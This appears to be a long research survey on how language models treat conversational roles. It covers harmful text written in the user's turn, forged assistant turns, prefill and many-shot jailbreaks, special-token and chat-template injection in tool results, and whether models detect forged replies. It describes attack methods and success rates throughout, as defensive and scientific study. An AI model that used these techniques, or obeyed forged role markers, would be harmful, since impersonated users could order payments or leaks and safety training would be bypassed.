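There is much less evidence on whether models write more dangerous content as the user. It consists mainly of informal trials in 2026 with two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The tester wrote the start of a dangerous plan or set of instructions in the user's turn and let the model continue it.

Qwen continued such text much more readily when writing as the user than as the assistant, where it often changed course partway through. The user text still showed some signs of safety training. Qwen sometimes added a disclaimer in the user's voice, and in one example it turned a plan to cause harm into curiosity about the theory. It also slipped into the halting, self-questioning style of its private reasoning, although it was supposed to be writing as a person.

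Gemma could barely write as a user. It tended to repeat a single word endlessly, or to switch to the assistant's voice and answer the message it was meant to be writing, usually without marking the change of turn. These failures don't show that Gemma would withhold dangerous material if it could write convincingly as a user.

The trials covered two models and produced a few published examples but no counts, so we can't use them to estimate how much less safe a model is when it writes the user's turn. No published study seems to measure harmfulness systematically by role.

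Such a study would need to define harm carefully. Real users do ask for dangerous things, so a model that writes a dangerous request as the user may only be predicting accurately, and the request gives nobody any new ability. A simulated user who sets out a working method could give someone that ability, so a judge would have to score the usable detail in the text and ignore any hostile tone.

The study would also need to use the same opening words in both roles. A prefill alone can defeat a model's refusals, as the earlier attacks on Llama-3 showed, so the rate of harmful continuations in the user's turn would have to be compared with the rate for the same prefill in the assistant's turn. Testing the pretrained version as well would show whether safety training had reduced harmful content in the user's turn at all, even if by less than in the assistant's.

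### When the model writes a poor user

Gemma's problem is common enough to distort a safety test. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models answer questions and then write the user's next message. A language model judged whether each message was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. The failures included repeating the original question, continuing the assistant's answer and writing out plans.

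When the models always chose the most probable next token, they rarely wrote genuine follow-ups. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 41% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but five of the eight models wrote no genuine follow-ups to those problems. Random sampling produced more of them. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the 27-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 0% to 22%. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was still only 0.1%.

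A safety test that used only the most probable tokens could therefore find almost no harmful user messages because the model was repeating the question. The researchers also cut off the end of the assistant's answers, and on the mathematics problems the model then wrote far more genuine follow-ups. A model's ability to write as a user therefore depends on the context as well as its training.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns. The training targeted only the assistant's replies, but the model also wrote genuine follow-ups more often in the user's turn. As with the invented Anthropic researchers in AuditBench, training on one role changed what the model wrote in the other.

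Chat models can still predict what users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict real users' messages using perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual tokens, so lower is better. On a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the chat version of Llama-3-8B scored 26.2 and the pretrained version 98.3. The pretrained model may have done badly partly because the chat format was unfamiliar to it. A model of the same size that the researchers trained specifically to write user messages scored 5.6.

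That model started from the pretrained version of Llama, which lacks the usual safety training, and Naous and colleagues warn that it may be more prone to toxic language than a chat model. Starting from a chat model gave worse predictions of what users write, so developers who want realistic simulated users have a reason to start from the version with less safety training.

### Assistant traits that spread to the user

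Most developers who need a simulated user still tell an ordinary chat model to play one. This differs from user-turn sampling, because an instruction sets the role and the user marker need not be involved, but it does show how persistent the assistant's habits are. In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, the user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A simulator failed if it supplied one. GPT-4o, the better assistant, stayed in the user's role in only 39% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 80%, compared with 91–98% for models trained to write as users.

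If helpfulness can spread this way, caution might too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah report a suggestive result from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a conversation in which a user flips a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model fills in the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

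A model that was only predicting an honest user's report of a fair coin flip should give heads and tails about equal probability. One explanation for the skew is that the assistant's preference for the harmless task influenced what the model wrote as the user. But a language model may also favor the word "heads" for reasons unrelated to the tasks. If the preference is the cause, the result should reverse when the harmful task is assigned to heads. Even if it does, steering a story away from an unwanted task is different from refusing to write dangerous instructions in the user's voice.

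Safety training also affects how a model reads the user's words. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gave a model a message in which the user reports taking Tylenol and no longer feeling pain. The dose was either a standard 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg. Partway through the message, before the user had asked for anything, they used a technique that translates a model's internal state into words. In the post-trained model, the words included "safe" for the standard dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. In the pretrained model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

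So post-training had changed how the model processed the user's text. This is expected, because a good reply to someone who has taken an overdose depends on noticing the dose. But Gurnee and colleagues' result is about a message the model was reading, and doesn't show whether the same assessment would restrain the model if it were writing the message.

### Measuring how close a model is to its Assistant persona

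Researchers can also look for the Assistant persona directly in a model's internal activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers, and did the same for answers in the models' normal voice. The Assistant Axis is the difference

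v = μ_assistant − μ_roles

where μ_assistant is the average for the normal voice and μ_roles is the average over the characters the model fully played. The projection of a new activation h onto this direction, ⟨h, v⟩, measures how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. They drifted away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature.

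The researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play a character and answer an innocuous question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations suggests that position on the axis accounts for 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

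To test whether the direction has a causal effect, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from falling below a threshold τ on the axis. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 2, the rule adds 3v to bring the projection up to 5. A projection of 6 stays at 6. Applying the rule at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on capability tests. Some of the models' harmlessness therefore seems to belong to the Assistant persona, as the persona selection model would predict.

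These measurements all come from the assistant's turn, even when the model is playing a demon. Researchers could apply the same method to messages the model writes as the user. If those messages were far from the Assistant end and contained more dangerous detail than the assistant's replies to matched prompts, that would be good evidence that safety training was confined to one persona.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations. This "user" direction pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits they measured, such as being cooperative and accommodating, though only modestly. Pushing the model's activations along this direction made its requests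 shorter and more casual. At the most responsive layer, its average score for sounding like a user rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In simulated tutoring sessions, steering the model too strongly made it exaggerate the user behavior it had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. In a separate test, strong steering made the model predict that real users would give up on a conversation earlier than they did.

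Jeong and colleagues wanted to make simulators more realistic, and they tested the simulators' style and persistence. A simulator that is less like an assistant might also be less careful about what it writes. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant end of their axis, role-play jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often. The user direction may not have the same effect, since moving toward a user is only one of many ways to move away from the Assistant.

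## Why do models accept forged assistant turns?

Many models continue from a forged assistant turn as though they had generated it. One explanation is that training makes models less likely to accept statements from users, but not statements attributed to the models themselves.

*Trojan Horse Prompting* calls this asymmetric safety alignment. The paper argues that safety training ties refusal to the user label. It also argues that this training does little to make a model correct itself when harmful text appears in an assistant turn the model didn't write, because such turns are rare in the training data.

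Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trace the gap between roles to training data. Text with the assistant's label is usually "on-policy", meaning that it matches how the model is supposed to behave, while user and tool text comes from elsewhere and may contain errors, insults or harmful requests. The assistant label is therefore a good predictor of acceptable text, and attackers exploit this by forging assistant turns.

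*Trojan Horse Prompting* offers little evidence for its hypothesis. The paper covers one Google image model and states that forged messages work better than established jailbreaks, but it includes only a few sample images and no success rates.

Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) ran a broader test in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, which covered 18 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 11 kinds of prohibited content. They invented a short earlier exchange in which the assistant seemed willing to help, then had the user accept the help. Nearly all the models produced prohibited content, usually on the first attempt. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted about half of the tasks, and two Llama-2 models resisted all of them.

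Russinovich and Salem tried each task five times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. By that measure, a model with a 30% chance of complying on each attempt would be counted as vulnerable 83% of the time. They report no results for the same requests without the forged exchange, or with the same words in a user message. So the study shows that forged history works on many models, but not how much of the effect comes from the assistant label.

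### Why the model can't look up what it said

Russinovich and Salem trace the problem to stateless APIs, in which the developer's program sends the conversation history with each request. This makes the service easier to scale, but the provider has no copy of the real conversation to compare with the one it receives. The provider could detect changes by keeping a copy or signing each reply.

A chat model has no separate record of which earlier turns it wrote. A transformer computes its internal state from the tokens it receives, so the same tokens produce the same state, apart from small numerical differences, whether the model wrote them or someone typed them in. The model can detect a forged turn only if the text looks unlike something it would have written.

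An experiment from Anthropic suggests that some models judge whether they intended a word in their reply by comparing it with their earlier activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey prefilled a model's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked about the word in the next turn, the model said it was an accident. He then repeated the test but inserted the model's internal representation of "bread" into its activations before the reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

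The model therefore seems to check a reply against what its earlier internal state made likely. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Such a check could catch a strange word but would be much less useful against a forged reply the model might plausibly have given.

### Staying consistent with earlier text

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in a way that fits what came before. In most dialogue, someone who agrees to do something then does it. A model that has learned this pattern may comply after a forged agreement even if the assistant label itself has no special effect.

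Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how strong this pull is by testing it in the opposite direction. They gave 330 harmful instructions to pretrained models without safety training. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the Gemma-7B base model 85.4%. Starting each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had learned from their pretraining text how a refusal usually continues.

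The persona selection model leads to a similar prediction. If a model infers which character it is playing from earlier replies, a forged reply that agrees to cause harm is evidence that the character would cause harm. Russinovich and Salem also noticed that after a model revealed restricted information on one topic, it could become more likely to share related details, though they give no figures.

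### Protection in the first few tokens

A model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text is more dangerous if its alignment is shallow, as the prefill attacks on Llama-3 suggested. Qi and colleagues found that when they gave harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To see how deep the training went, they compared each chat model with its pretrained version. They took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and had both models predict them token by token. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

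Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the chat model's probability that token v comes next, and q(v) is the pretrained model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the pretrained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, it is 0.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

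This follows from how the training works. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training reduces the probability of starting a harmful reply to zero, the model never writes one on its own, even if it would always continue one that someone else had started. People who write example replies don't naturally begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because it scores replies the model writes itself. If the model always refuses from the first word, it never produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

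Qi and colleagues then trained the missing case directly. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time the model learned to refuse immediately. The other half, it first received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. The loss was

L = −α E[log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] − (1 − α) E[log π(y | x′)]

where E is an average over examples and k is the number of harmful tokens supplied. The second term trains the model to keep giving its original answers y to harmless requests x′. With α set to 0.2, this term had four times the weight of the first.

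The table shows how often Llama-2-7B completed a harmful answer when the reply already contained part of one.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that don't supply any of the reply. The success rate of optimised suffixes, strings that an algorithm designs to make the model agree, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same harmful instructions. The model's score on ordinary instructions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the longest prefill in the test was 40 tokens, well within the range the model had trained on, so the test doesn't show whether the model would recover later in a reply.

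Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues trained the original model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the largest changes were at the start of the reply. They then designed a loss that penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. At the end of training on the harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the standard one. After training on a harmless summarisation task, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%. The 23.4% rate fits the distillation results described earlier, in which harmless examples in the chat format weakened refusals.

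The weakness was still common two years later, when *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) described it as systematic across open-weight models.

Shallow alignment explains prefills better than it explains forged earlier turns. A forged turn ends before the new reply begins, so the model receives a new assistant header and generates the first words of the reply itself, where refusals are supposed to be strongest. The two attacks can also produce different results on the same model. Llama-2-7B completed about half of the prefilled harmful answers but resisted every forged exchange in the Microsoft study.

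Zhang and colleagues restored most refusals by adding a fresh header after hundreds of tokens of harmful text, which makes the success of forged turns more puzzling. The difference may be due to content, since Zhang and colleagues inserted openly harmful answers, while a forged offer to help may contain little that a safety check would detect.

### Learning from invented examples

Forged turns can also serve as examples for the model to follow. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, a process called in-context learning. For instance, a model given several English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Similarly, a forged history in which the assistant answers several harmful questions may lead the model to answer the next one.

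In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing up to hundreds of invented exchanges. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make every model in one comparison, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give answers typical of a malevolent personality.

The effect followed a power law in the number of exchanges, n:

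−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so a lower value means the answer is more likely. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the examples take effect, and K is the limit the curve approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the intercept and α the slope.

Suppose C is 40, α is 0.3 and K is zero. The value is 40 with one exchange, about 20 with ten and about 10 with 100. If safety training doubles C to 80, the value takes about 1,000 exchanges to fall to 10. The attack then needs ten times as many exchanges, but it still works if the prompt is long enough. To stop it at every length, training would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

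Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few invented exchanges, but did not change how quickly adding more made such answers more likely. Training models to respond properly to prompts with up to ten invented exchanges had the same result.

A likely reason is that the slope reflects a general ability to learn from examples. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Training a model to refuse lowers the chance of a harmful answer before it has seen any examples, but developers want the model to keep learning from examples, so nothing in ordinary training reduces that ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, which made the attack more effective on them.

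Invented exchanges on a variety of other topics still led the model to answer a final question about deception, while exchanges about discrimination alone did not. The model seems to pick up a general willingness to answer as well as facts about a subject.

Anil and colleagues also swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The slope stayed about the same, and the attack seemed to become more effective. This counts against the idea that models simply trust anything under the assistant label. A weaker version could still hold, in which the model works out from the pattern which speaker is the assistant. That would fit the researchers' finding that the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real ones as the examples went on.

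Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they changed the labels. They assumed that a provider would strip real role tags from a user's message, so an attacker would have to make up new ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching to made-up tags was enough to stop the jailbreaks in three of four test sets. Their models and labels differed from those in the earlier study, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

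They also changed the slope by fine-tuning the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and prompts with up to 65 invented exchanges that ended in a proper response. After this, adding exchanges no longer made harmful answers more likely in three of the four test sets, and in the fourth the likelihood rose more slowly than before. With 48 exchanges, the longest prompt they tested in most of the sets, the fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate reply. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

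The length of the training examples may explain why this worked when the earlier attempt didn't. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten exchanges and tested up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts about as long as the ones they tested. In the set where the slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start working again at about 256 exchanges. The evidence that recovery training works, for prefills or for invented exchanges, so far comes mainly from tests at lengths used in training.

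Anil and colleagues also tried placing a warning before and after an attack with 205 exchanges, which cut its success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. They didn't measure whether the warning made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

### Whose claims does a model believe?

If models trusted their own label more than the user's, they should side with the assistant when the two disagree. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested this on 52 models with conversations that had no moral content. The user and the assistant gave different values for the same thing, such as the color of a cup, and the model then had to state the value. Each speaker went last equally often. The score was

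bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where N_user and N_assistant count the answers that matched each speaker. A model that sided with the user 90 times out of 100 would score 0.8.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to that. Most models with ordinary instruction training favored the user, while pretrained models and reasoning models were close to neutral. Claude 4 and GPT-5 showed little or no bias.

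To find the cause, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on different kinds of data. Training on human preferences increased the bias toward the user, and training on worked reasoning reduced it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, could move the bias either way in a few hundred steps. The change carried over to realistic debates about philosophy and policy and barely affected scores on general ability tests.

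When Pan and colleagues read the reasoning of two models, they found that the models mostly returned the latest value, whichever speaker had given it. Because each speaker went last half the time, following this rule can give a model a neutral score near zero without any careful weighing of the two speakers' claims.

These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which models accept everything that appears in their own turns. They don't rule out a narrower version, in which models don't check their own turns for harm. In a typical forged history, the supposed assistant offers something and the user accepts, so the two don't disagree and a bias toward the user gives no protection. Instruction-trained Llama models favored the user in the color test, yet Llama-3.1-8B complied with all 11 tasks in the Microsoft study. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether changing the bias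 also changes how a model responds to forged turns.

### Can a model notice a forged reply?

Some large models can detect that a reply in their history isn't theirs. Africa, Souly and colleagues reported in *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 forum post, that this ability was inconsistent and shallow, and that it rarely appeared without prompting. Several of the same researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, contributed to a longer study in June.

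In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?", because a model might reject a harmful reply without realising that someone else had written it. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier turn. They measured resistance by whether the model returned to its usual preference, and detection by asking it afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

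Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the changes to its reasoning but only about 9% of the forged earlier turns. It never flagged genuine text. These estimates are cautious because the model had to answer immediately without reasoning. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning.

Whether Opus flagged a forgery often didn't match whether it resisted it. With forged earlier turns, Opus returned to its own preference without flagging the forgery in 28% of cases. In another 4%, it flagged the forgery after going along with it, which is nearly half of the forgeries it detected. When the inserted text was the start of the current reply, Opus flagged the change but still complied 28% of the time. The question came after Opus had answered, so these figures can't show whether it noticed anything while answering.

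When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Claude models detected more changes but didn't resist them much more often. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted reasoning went against the model's usual preference. A model can therefore return to its normal behavior without recognising the forgery, because that behavior is strongly established.

In realistic transcripts, models sometimes relied on misleading clues. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the assistant turns in a set of programming tasks, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 was more likely to say it had written successful work than failed work. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had mistakenly added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

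A fairer comparison used the same conversations for 14 models and replaced some of the assistant's turns with text from another source. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Wang and colleagues just asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In one hand-picked example, Opus 4.5 read a forged confession to fraud, said it would not have written it, and refused to continue.

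When a model denies that it intended a harmful prefilled reply, it may largely be refusing the harmful content rather than recognizing the prefill. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled harmful answers in ten open-weight models and then asked each model whether it had meant to say that. In cases where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the replies as intended. Qwen3-14B had the lowest rate, at 12.7%.

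When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or said they hadn't intended it. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models, the models claimed prefilled replies about as often as natural ones. Removing random directions also had some effect on several models, so the refusal direction isn't the whole explanation. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Most of the Qwen models disowned many prefilled replies when asked about intent, but almost never said yes when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply.

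Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the question about intent correctly. All the models with at least 8 billion parameters got better at telling prefilled replies from natural ones, but most of the nine also became more likely to comply with a harmful prefill, with the attack's success rate rising by as much as 28.6 percentage points. The training scored only the answer about intent, not the harmful text. But the same weights produce both, so training a model to deny that it intended a harmful reply can also make it more likely to write one.

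## How can ordinary text pass for a role marker?

A developer can send an invented history through the API, but someone who writes a web page or an email can forge a turn only by including text that looks like the end of the tool's message and the start of a message from another role.

Typed role markers can pass for real ones in two ways. The software may convert them into real special tokens, so that the model receives exactly what it would receive at a genuine boundary. Correct tokenisation prevents this by passing the markers on as ordinary tokens, but the model may treat them as a boundary anyway.

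### When typed text becomes a real special token

The conversion fault resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes that text as part of the command. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, attributes this comparison to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who warned about tokenisers that convert special tokens wherever they appear in the input.

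The remedy is to let only the template insert special tokens. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company switched to this approach after its first tokeniser encoded the markers as ordinary text, which any user could type. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's software has had an option to split special tokens found in text into ordinary tokens.

Many systems went without this protection. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated that almost no open models had Hugging Face's protection switched on. They sent text-only requests that spelled out the special tokens for an image or a video. Several serving engines, the programs that run a model and handle requests to it, crashed trying to process a picture that wasn't there. Commercial cloud platforms were vulnerable too. Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft fixed the problem,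 but the developers of four serving engines had not responded. Ding and colleagues also searched for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none.

OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the crash in vLLM, a popular serving engine, as fixed in version 0.20.0 (*CVE-2026-44222*, 2026). Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM 0.11.0 also let role markers through. They typed six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as real special tokens.

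Hugging Face's option splits only tokens that are listed as special in a model's settings. In many models, the markers around tool calls and tool results are listed as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the option leaves them intact. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models that Zhan and colleagues checked, 255 had at least one exposed marker of this kind. Their alternative encodes outside text separately, using a copy of the tokeniser that can't produce special tokens. It changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs, so it should rarely interfere with normal use.

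### Imitated templates in tool results

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much a forged template adds to an ordinary prompt injection. They wrapped instructions hidden in tool results in imitation system and user turns, using the target model's own format. They ran the attack on two benchmarks. InjecAgent checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result. AgentDojo gives the agent a longer task and checks whether it achieves the attacker's goal while working on it.

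Across six open-weight models, the forged template raised the average success rate from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo. In another version, the attackers forged a seven-turn dialogue in which the assistant gradually came to accept the attacker's request. This succeeded 52% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with about 8% for the same dialogue in plain text.

The effect varied widely. On AgentDojo, the template raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 0.3% to 51.4%. On InjecAgent, it raised the rate for Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Grok-2's template has few distinctive markers, and Chang and colleagues suggest that an imitation of it therefore carries less authority.

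Templates borrowed from other models sometimes worked too, which matters because companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the templates of their closed models. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. The template of Google's open Gemma 3 raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Against open models on InjecAgent, borrowed templates often did worse than plain text. They tended to work better the more they resembled the target's own template. An attacker who doesn't know which model is behind an agent can also combine several templates. Chang and colleagues tried this on three models, and it worked better than plain text on all of them.

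These results don't show whether the models treated ordinary text as real role markers. Chang and colleagues reached every model through a hosted service, so they couldn't see whether the markers they typed became real special tokens. When they replaced the letters in the markers with lookalikes from other alphabets, the attack's advantage over plain text almost disappeared. The attack may have relied on real special tokens, or the altered markers may have been too unlike the real ones to work as imitations.

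In another test, researchers changed 10% of the template's characters at random, and the attack still worked better than plain text. An altered marker can't convert to a special token, so this result suggests that text can pass for a role marker by resembling one. But a 12-character marker would have no characters changed about 28% of the time, so some markers may have been left intact.

### Impersonating the user with ordinary tokens

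Edelman and colleagues tested only imitations of role markers. Their attacker could put any text into a tool result, and nothing filtered or escaped its characters, but the typed markers still reached the model as ordinary tokens. This threat model is permissive, since many applications alter quotation marks or line breaks when they package a tool's output, but the researchers wanted to test the model rather than the packaging. Their forged text continued the conversation, making it seem that the assistant had finished the user's task and the user had then asked for something else.

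An attack like this can fail even when the impersonation succeeds, because the model may refuse the same request from a real user, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Edelman and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user asked for it. For each model, they randomly drew more than 100 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's workspace collection.

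| Model | Real user asks | Injected text asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro carried out 66.6% of the tasks for the real user and 61.7% for the forged one. Dividing 61.7 by 66.6 gives 0.926, so the forged requests worked 92.6% as often as genuine ones. (Some other rows are off by a tenth or two because of rounding.)

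Claude Opus 5 followed only 29.7% of the injected requests, a much lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro's. But it did only 28.6% of the same tasks at baseline, when the real user asked. Its low rate therefore reflects the tasks and isn't evidence that it noticed the forgery or is harder to fool.

A ratio above 100% is possible because the two rates come from separate runs. If a model happened to carry out 30 of 100 genuine requests and 31 of 100 forged ones, the ratio would be 103%. Edelman and colleagues say the figure for Opus 5 is within the margin of error, and they doubt that the model is really more likely to follow injections than its user's requests.

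The attack was easier in the permissive setting but didn't depend on it. AgentDojo normally packages tool results in a data format called YAML, which escapes some characters. In that format, forged requests to GPT-5.4 still worked 86.6% as often as genuine ones, while the attack on Opus 5 failed. Edelman and colleagues then switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks in the forged text. Forged requests worked 82.6% as often as genuine ones on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% as often on Opus 5, so Opus 5's resistance under YAML did not carry over to JSON.

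Many AgentDojo tasks are suspicious no matter who asks for them. In one, the agent has to forward a security code to a stranger and delete the original email. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a second testbed of 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and drew both the user's and the attacker's tasks from it. Each task ended in a specific action, which showed whether the model had followed the user or the forged text. Without an injection, every model took the right action more than 95% of the time.

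GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 followed the forged request every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so more than 98% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it only 72.5% of the time, but forged requests worked almost as well on it as genuine ones in AgentDojo, so it wasn't resistant in general.

These experiments test whether an attacker can impersonate the user, not whether a model will carry out harmful requests. Paying an invoice is appropriate when the user asks for it, so a model that pays one because it mistakes an attacker's text for the user's request might still refuse a dangerous request from anyone. Impersonation can still do a lot of damage, because the attacker can order whatever the user could, including payments and copies of private files.

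### How much does a real special token add?

Zhan and colleagues measured the difference between real and imitated markers directly. They ran open-weight models on their own machines, so they could choose which tokens the model received. They kept the forged text identical, character for character, and sent its markers either as special tokens or as ordinary ones. Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which could affect the model by itself. In the version with special tokens, they therefore split some ordinary words to make the prompts equally long. The value of the special tokens to the attacker is then

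Δ = ASR(real markers) − ASR(imitated markers)

where ASR is the attack success rate. The table gives the rates on InjecAgent for attacks that tried to make the agent take a harmful action. The last column is for the same instruction with plain words as role labels.

| Model | Real special tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
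| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

For GLM-4.5, Δ is 60 percentage points (71.1 − 11.1). It is about as large for Llama and Seed-OSS, where imitated markers did worse than plain role labels, but only 8 points for Qwen. Deng and colleagues had earlier found no effect on Qwen3-8B, but they measured the probability of the attacker's tool call. When Zhan and colleagues repeated that measurement, the probability was already above 99% and had almost no room to rise or fall.

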